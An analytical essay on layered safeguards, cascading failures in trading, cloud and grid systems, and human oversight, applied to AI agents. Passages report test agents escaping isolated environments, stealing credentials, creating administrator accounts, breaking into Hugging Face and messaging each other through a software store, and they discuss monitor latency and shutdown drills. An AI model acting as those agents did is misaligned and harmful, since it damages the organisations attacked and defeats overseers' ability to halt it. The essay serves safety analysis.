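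The mistaken belief that the environments were isolated also weakened other safeguards, much as a common-cause failure does. Anthropic ran the models without the protections against hacking that it builds into its released models. This is standard in such tests but relies heavily on isolation. The models got the same mistaken belief from their prompt. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real system in all four runs of one incident, but in two of them reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Another model, which Anthropic used only for research, concluded that it was outside the exercise and stopped by itself.

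Continuous monitoring can detect a failure of isolation quickly. When an OpenAI model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September 2026, the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

### Stand-down drills

An off switch can also have hidden faults, so it needs a check like the annual valve test. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill. An organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer reach its systems. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough, because it may still be able to use its tools. The article recommends withholding system access from agents until they pass the drill. It also recommends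 testing them as a team, because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart worked together in the Hugging Face break-in.

A thorough drill would also check the systems around the agents. Staff at the company that pays its suppliers through an agent could halt the agent halfway through a batch of test payments, then check that the bank had held the payments, that nothing had restarted the agent, and that no one was paid twice when staff restarted it. A hospital could disconnect the software from a set of infusion pumps on a test bench and check that each pump kept to its last confirmed rate.

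Twenty successful drills show only that the off switch probably fails less than about 14% of the time. An organisation can easily run hundreds of drills on a copy of the system, but the copy may differ from the real one in ways nobody has noticed, as Anthropic's test environments differed from their description. Drills on the live system are more convincing but interrupt the service, so the organisation needs a working fallback before it can run them safely. An agent that recognises a drill might also behave differently in a real emergency, which is a reason to test whether staff can cut off its access without its cooperation.

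### Safety cases

Someone has to judge whether drills and failure rates provide enough evidence to rely on a safeguard. In some industries, such as nuclear power, operators present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems do the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) later drew on the experience of older industries to rethink how developers should write these cases.

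On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) may continue. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines did not cover the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

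A safety case could establish some useful things about an AI system. Suppose a developer claims that if an agent in training reaches the internet, staff will stop it within minutes. The safety case would divide this claim into smaller ones: the environment has no outside connection, a monitor detects any attempt to make one, and an alarm pauses the training run. The developer would support each claim with records of drills and of attempts to break out. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments for this purpose. The developer would also have to consider what could defeat both the isolation and the monitor. If Anthropic had been required to supply evidence of isolation, it might have found its misconfiguration before a model exposed it.

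It is much harder to show that a model will behave well in situations unlike its tests. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI may not be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. A new model may also differ so much from the last that the old test results no longer apply, and the developer has to build a new record of successes.

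Even in an established industry, a safety case can make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A good safety case needs a reviewer willing to conclude that the system is not safe enough.

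### When imperfect layers are worth having

OpenAI takes the view that layered safeguards don't have to be perfect or fully independent to reduce risk, and Knight and Leveson's own figures support this. On average, a single program from their experiment failed in about 700 of the million cases. In a majority vote among three of the programs picked at random, at least two would have failed together in only about 37 cases. With independent programs, that number would have been about one, but the vote still cut the risk by a factor of 19.

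The benefit of layering safeguards depends on the layers having at least some different weaknesses and on how often something can try to get past them. A barrier that fails 1% of the time is valuable against a rare accident, but an attacker or an AI agent that can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. The barrier is much more useful if the first failed attempt raises an alarm and someone stops the rest.

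An extra layer can also encourage people to take more risk. Two valves that share half their faults both fail in 2.6% of emergencies, compared with 5% for a single valve. If managers then run the plant so hard that emergencies become three times as common, accidents increase by more than half. AECL did something similar when it relied on software and left out many of the Therac-25's interlocks. A new safeguard reduces risk only if it does not create a comparable hazard and the people who rely on it keep the other safeguards working.

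## Failures that spread through connected systems

An extra safeguard can backfire even if nobody takes more risk because of it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, and that adding safeguards can make them worse. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The control room indicator registered the command to close the valve, not the valve's position, so the operators thought it was shut. They concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

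### Normal accidents

Perrow's argument begins with interactive complexity, his term for the way parts of a system affect one another that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these never interact, but nobody can test them all to find out which do, so some combinations of small faults will surprise operators.

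People can manage surprises if they have time to work them out. Perrow's next premise is that tightly coupled systems don't give them that time, because they run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, though they may still be rare.

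His last premise is that safeguards add their own parts and connections. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, engineers added metal plates beneath the core as a late safety measure. In October 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. When a complex system develops a strange fault, the people closest to it need freedom to investigate and improvise, because no procedure covers it. But in a tightly coupled system, an improvised step in one place can disrupt another within seconds, so everyone has to follow a central plan. An organisation cannot easily train the same people to do both. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons rather than try to manage them better.

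He wrote mainly about plants, ships and aircraft. Computer systems are often more complex and run much faster. Four of their failures show different ways a fault can spread.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which Securities and Exchange Commission staff wrote with the US futures regulator.

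At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the official account, which says the program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Mother Jones (2010) reported that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and then resold them to one another, which regulators called "hot-potato" trading. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 on balance. The reselling raised the volume, so the mutual fund company's program sold faster.

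A rough calculation shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands n times in the next minute. Each of these sales then adds n trades to the volume, and the program responds by selling another 0.09n contracts. If n is below about 11, each round of selling is smaller than the last and the loop dies out, but above that each round is larger. The real market was more complicated, but most cascades have a similar threshold, where a failure spreads if it causes, on average, more than one further failure before someone intervenes.

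The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Its price then steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, which was a safe state for each firm but left the market with so few buyers that some shares sold for a cent. Prices had mostly recovered by 3 p.m., and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, so there is no agreed figure for the losses.

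US authorities later argued that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had also contributed to the crash. They prosecuted him for placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists still disagree about how much difference his orders made.

### Knight Capital

The Flash Crash involved many firms' programs, but two years later a single server did comparable damage to one firm, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. Knight's router, a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the old function's switch. According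 to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

On 1 August the new software's first orders arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth server the switch revived the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, which took it to the edge of bankruptcy, and its successor later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

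Knight's staff saw the positions growing but could not tell why. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too. This is a clear example of Perrow's point that people can make a failure worse when they do not understand it.

Knight could still have stopped the fault without understanding it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. On average, Knight took on about $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Staff had also received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

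### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends this software small files that help it recognise new kinds of attack. It released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields but the file supplied 21. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read beyond the end of its list and Windows crashed. Earlier files of the same type had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software had never needed to read it.

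CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the file had already put more than 8 million computers into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file from each machine by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

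The fault reached all the computers from the same source rather than passing from one to another, so this was a very large common-cause failure. The computers had little else in common, and many would have kept working if their owners had not installed the safeguard.

### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its centre in northern Virginia had an outage that lasted about 14 and a half hours. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down. Amazon published no figure for its customers' losses. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

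The fault began in the automation that maintained the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. One program, the Planner, drew up lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, installed the lists from separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of any one of them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of the copies interfered with each other:

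1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the installed one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor installed a much newer list.
3. The first Enactor finally installed its old list over the newer one, relying on the check it had made earlier.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting old lists, including the one now in use.

DynamoDB's name then had no address, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the failure had already spread. The software that managed Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, so many attempts timed out and rejoined the queue that it made no progress. Amazon had no procedure for this. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart parts of the system.

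New servers then came into service before receiving their network settings. Automatic health checks marked some working machines as faulty and removed them, which left the others with more traffic. Engineers turned off this automatic removal just over seven hours after the DynamoDB repair.

Amazon's outage supports Perrow's view of safeguards better than the other three do. Amazon ran the extra Enactors for reliability, and the error arose from the interaction between them. Another protective feature locked customers out of the support centre. Amazon had designed the centre to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with wrong information.

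### Keeping a failure local

Engineers can loosen the coupling at chosen points so that a failure stops there. A pre-trade limit does this by checking each order before it leaves the broker. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring such controls, and Knight was subject to it. In its compliance review, Knight confirmed that its existing controls worked but did not examine what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It corrected that system without checking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

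A staged rollout sends a new version to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for these files. However, staging delays protection against new attacks for the remaining computers, and it misses faults that take time to appear. Knight had installed its software on a few servers a day from 27 July, but no fault appeared because the orders that used the old switch did not begin until 1 August.

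Grid operators can split a power network into islands, each of which must balance its own supply and demand. On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. Other lines overloaded and disconnected, and the European grid broke into three parts. The western part was about 9 gigawatts short of power, so automatic relays cut off around 15 million households to keep the rest supplied. Operators rejoined the three parts after 38 minutes.

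The relays did limited harm to prevent a much larger blackout. However, splitting the network doesn't always keep the power on in the section that is cut off. On 28 April 2025, the lines between Spain and France disconnected when the Spanish grid was already failing. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power, but nearly all of the rest of Europe kept its supply.

### Whether trading halts work

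A trading halt gives people time to look for errors and buyers time to return. The evidence from the Flash Crash is encouraging but inconclusive. Slides that the SEC (2010) prepared for its advisers date the rebound to the five-second pause in the E-mini, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buying interest then increased. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal. But the trade association FIA noted that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before, so the pause had not restored normal conditions, and no one can say what would have happened without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

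Halting trading on only one exchange may send the selling to others. On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch worsened the crash.

Halts may also cause the selling they are supposed to prevent. Traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, which pushes the price down towards the level that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues derived this "magnet effect" from a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices reached both levels within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening.

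The United States had a different experience in March 2020. Falls of 7% halted its stock market for 15 minutes on four days, but prices didn't reach the next trigger, at 13%, on any of those days. The wider gap between triggers may explain some of the difference, because US traders had less reason to fear that the market was about to close for the day. It seems that halts can attract selling but don't always, and that their design matters.

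### Two replies to Perrow

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow predicted. They spent time with air traffic controllers and with the crews of US aircraft carriers, who land planes about a minute apart on a crowded, moving deck. They credited the good safety records of these high-reliability organisations to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to report mistakes.

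They also had an answer to the conflict between local discretion and central command. On an aircraft carrier, orders normally come down the ranks, but during flight operations authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who spots a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

This is good evidence that organisations can combine the two kinds of management, but it is hard to apply to the computer failures. Carrier crews practise the same tasks thousands of times, whereas Knight's staff faced an unfamiliar failure that was costing them about $10 million a minute. Air traffic control is also less tightly coupled than it looks, because controllers keep planes miles apart to allow time to correct mistakes.

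A good safety record may also be partly due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes many near-accidents in the history of US nuclear forces. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

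Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, disagrees with Perrow for another reason. She argues that accidents come from inadequate control rather than complexity itself. In her view, a system is a set of controllers, human and automatic, that act on the levels below them and receive feedback. An accident happens when the controllers fail to enforce a constraint that safety depends on.

Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses analysts want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Analysts then draw the system's controllers, commands and feedback. They ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is not given, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early or too late, or ends at the wrong time. They then look for possible causes, such as missing feedback. This approach fits the four computer failures well.

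| Failure | Constraint that the system needed | Missing control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flash Crash | Do not sell faster than buyers can absorb | The selling program took no account of price |
| Knight Capital | Do not trade more shares than customers ordered | Another part of the system knew the orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information |
| CrowdStrike | Do not install a file that crashes the computer everywhere at once | No small group of computers received the file first |
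| AWS | Do not replace a newer list with an older one | The Enactor checked the list's age only at the start |

A defender of Perrow can reply that these constraints look obvious only in hindsight. That is fair for Amazon, whose engineers had planned for delays and failures but not for that particular sequence of events. It is less persuasive for Knight and CrowdStrike, because a position limit at Knight or a staged rollout at CrowdStrike would have contained the damage even though nobody had identified the fault.

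Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, because it has no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. Leveson's approach gives designers more practical guidance, but Perrow's warning still applies to the controls they add. Amazon's health checks, for example, did harm because they acted on misleading feedback. Some of the best protection comes from simple limits that work whatever the cause of a failure, and from testing how those limits affect the rest of the system.

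### Applying the method to AI

In June 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a typical company from public documents, rather than studying a real one from the inside, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restrictions on the agent's access.

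An analysis using STPA identified the risk that a working off switch will be used too late. The monitoring system may take time to raise an alarm, and the company's procedures may delay the decision to halt the agent. If an alarm takes 30 minutes and the agent acts every ten seconds, the agent will take 180 more actions before anyone is alerted to the first.

Another method examines how ordinary work can weaken a sound design. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught a problem, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent produces more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards, as a shared fault disables two valves. Replacing the model can suddenly have the same effect if the company has tuned its monitoring to the old one.

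The remaining method looked for gaps in developers' published safety plans. Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to widen an agent's use, but none with authority to narrow or pause it. They suggest that companies check continually whether their safeguards match the model's abilities, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model when they don't. They also want companies to track the time from alarm to intervention, the number and age of exceptions, and whether reviewers can keep up with the agent's output. The findings are possibilities rather than observed failures, and Carlucci and colleagues do not rank them by likelihood.

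*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviews 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure. It describes several ways AI could help failures spread. Many operators may rely on the same model, so one compromised update could affect all of them. Automated decisions may spread a failure faster than people can respond, and protective AI systems may react to one another and amplify a disturbance.

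The review recommends limiting what each AI system can do and connect to, mapping the services it depends on, and keeping a way to reverse its actions and continue without it. It also recommends measuring the total time from when a failure starts to when it is contained, because fast detection achieves little if nobody has the authority to respond.

Neither study shows that AI has made cascades more likely. Only 23 of the sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders. They call the evidence on cascades sparse and note that the counts reflect what people have written about, not how often incidents happen. The four failures above involved ordinary automation, which shows that cascades do not require advanced AI.

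There are still reasons to expect AI to add to the risk. Different language models often share mistakes, and separate agents may work together, as in the Hugging Face break-in. AI could also reduce the risk by helping engineers find a faulty update or notice a cascade sooner. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how often failures spread in similar systems with and without AI. Companies may not want to publish such details, since attackers could use them. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. Infrastructure operators could do the same.

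## People as the last safeguard

Many institutions rely on a person to catch whatever their automatic safeguards miss. The best evidence for this practice comes from the Cold War, when duty officers recognised several warnings of nuclear attack as false.

### False warnings of attack

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered live warning computers, and screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Missiles from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and missiles from submarines less. Officers checked with the stations that received data directly from the warning satellites and radars, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded in about six minutes that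 there was no attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off during the alarm, the latter without the president.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD had no sign of an attack, the numbers kept changing, and different command posts saw different figures. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the faulty chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two.

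The officers were lucky that both faults were in the computers that processed or passed on the warnings, because the satellites and radars were still reporting accurately. In 1980 the erratic numbers also revealed the fault, and a steady, plausible number would have been harder to dismiss.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had much less evidence to check a warning against. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Colleagues watching the satellite's visual images saw no missiles, but the view was poor, and ground radar could not confirm or rule out an attack for about another 15 minutes. Within a few minutes Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would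 not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He also said it was lucky he was on shift, because he had trained as an engineer and his colleagues were career soldiers who would probably have passed the warning on as genuine. Passing it on might not have led to war. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched missiles on a satellite warning alone.

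These cases show that people can notice what a warning system has missed, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. Even if the three alarms were a fair sample, three successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level used for testing safeguards.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person is often a weak backup for a machine. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

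Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Taking over from the automation is also difficult, because it requires practised skill and a clear idea of what the process has been doing. An operator who has only been watching may have neither, and the automation is most likely to hand over control when something unusual has happened.

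If an institution uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits her argument closely. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots, who had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, put the plane into a stall. It hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

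*Making Automation Work*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a related "automation paradox" in which operators pay less attention as automation becomes more reliable, so accidents become rarer but often more severe. Its main example is a crash on the Washington Metro in June 2009 that killed nine people. The article appeared before investigators had settled the cause, and it suggested that the driver may have braked too slowly. Investigators later found that a track circuit had failed to detect a stopped train, so the automatic controls drove the next train towards it. The driver had no warning that the controls were wrong until she could see the train ahead, and although she then applied the emergency brake, it was too late to prevent the crash.

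Bainbridge's argument is about the cases that automation cannot handle, where a person has to succeed with little preparation. It does not imply that automation makes flying or rail travel more dangerous overall. Air travel became much safer during the decades when airlines automated more of it.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias makes people less likely to notice that the machine has failed. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer that announced important events. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without the computer missed the same events only 3% of the time, although both groups had the same accurate gauges.

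Automated advice can mislead experts too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

AI training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

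Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in an image before seeing an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct answer in 7% of cases, although the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. The figure isn't directly comparable with the others, but it is plausible that people resist bad advice better when they have already committed to an answer.

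The automated systems in these experiments made far more errors than a useful system would. The results may therefore exaggerate how much harm automation bias does in practice, since following good advice is usually sensible. But people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

Soldiers using the Patriot, an American air-defence system, had much less time than the doctors to judge its output. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because the plane's equipment had failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they could not easily check the track with anyone else because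 the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking the system would still need approval to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

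The Patriot crews had good reason to act fast, because they also faced real Iraqi missiles and could have died waiting for certainty. Still, requiring a person to press the button did not save the Tornado. The crew got most of their information from the system they were meant to check.

### Responsibility without control

Governments often require human oversight without showing that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on the use of algorithms by public bodies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

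Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms, and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, and when they override the algorithm they often make the decision worse. He argues that an oversight requirement can therefore do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and shifts responsibility from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies be required to produce evidence that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works, and to open that evidence to public review.

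The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an employee in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the employee absorbs the blame, which protects the company and its technology.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the driver to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a duty to watch the road and could have braked, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge said people do badly, and had removed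 a safeguard that did not depend on her attention.

### Thirty minutes to check an alarm

The speed of AI agents makes human oversight harder. On 2 September 2026, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's staff make shutdown decisions for now.

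OpenAI described how it monitors AI agents in its August report on the Hugging Face break-in. AI monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But if nobody answers the page, the agents keep running, because OpenAI is still building a system to stop them in that case.

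An agent can do lasting damage in half an hour. On 26 June 2026, agents in a test obtained an administrator's credentials for a software store on OpenAI's network and created two administrator accounts of their own within 22 minutes. Pausing the agents after half an hour would have left both accounts in place. On 11 July, agents extracted passwords and keys from Hugging Face's live systems and shared them with other agents 26 minutes later.

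Even so, the rule would be a great improvement on what happened on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the exercise they were working on |
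| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the tests |

If staff had followed the rule from the moment of the alert, they would have paused the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The break-in at Hugging Face also took hours, with the agents needing almost 13 to get from running commands on one part of its system to administrator access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the test environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay on an incident it had already studied.

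On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network. Staff investigated and found that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other systems. They connected this to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop. The agents already had administrator access to the store, and they kept it for another week. A faster alert would not have helped, because the staff had a warning, time to investigate and apparently the power to act. They may have seen the activity as normal for a test in which OpenAI had asked the agents to hack.

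OpenAI says some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Representative Greg Casar called the company's reply to Congress insufficient because it did not include the logs. Without the logs, the public cannot judge how clear the June warning was.

### Stopping first and checking afterwards

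Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI ultimately aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software would halt the agent at once, and a person would then decide whether it could resume. The main objection is that most alarms may be false.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is dangerous. Its monitor catches that one but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so staff receive about 100 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the checks take about 50 hours of staff time a day.

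They have to check the alarms whether or not the agents keep running. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, D the damage a dangerous agent would do during the check, and C the cost of pausing a harmless agent for that time. Pausing first is better on average if

pD > (1 − p)C

With 100 false alarms for each real one, an automatic stop is worthwhile only if the damage a dangerous agent would do in half an hour is more than 100 times the cost of a pause. If a pause costs £20, the damage must be more than £2,000. Automatic stops would probably be worthwhile for most tests and training runs, because a pause wastes some computing time but hurts nobody. For an AI that controls infusion pumps, they would be worthwhile only if the pumps could safely continue without it.

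Waiting to check a nuclear warning is dangerous if the attack is real, but acting on a false alarm is the greater risk because it could start a war that nobody can undo. This is a strong reason not to automate a launch, even for someone who favours automatic shutdown of AI agents. In general, it makes sense to let machines take protective steps that people can easily reverse and to require a person's decision for the rest.

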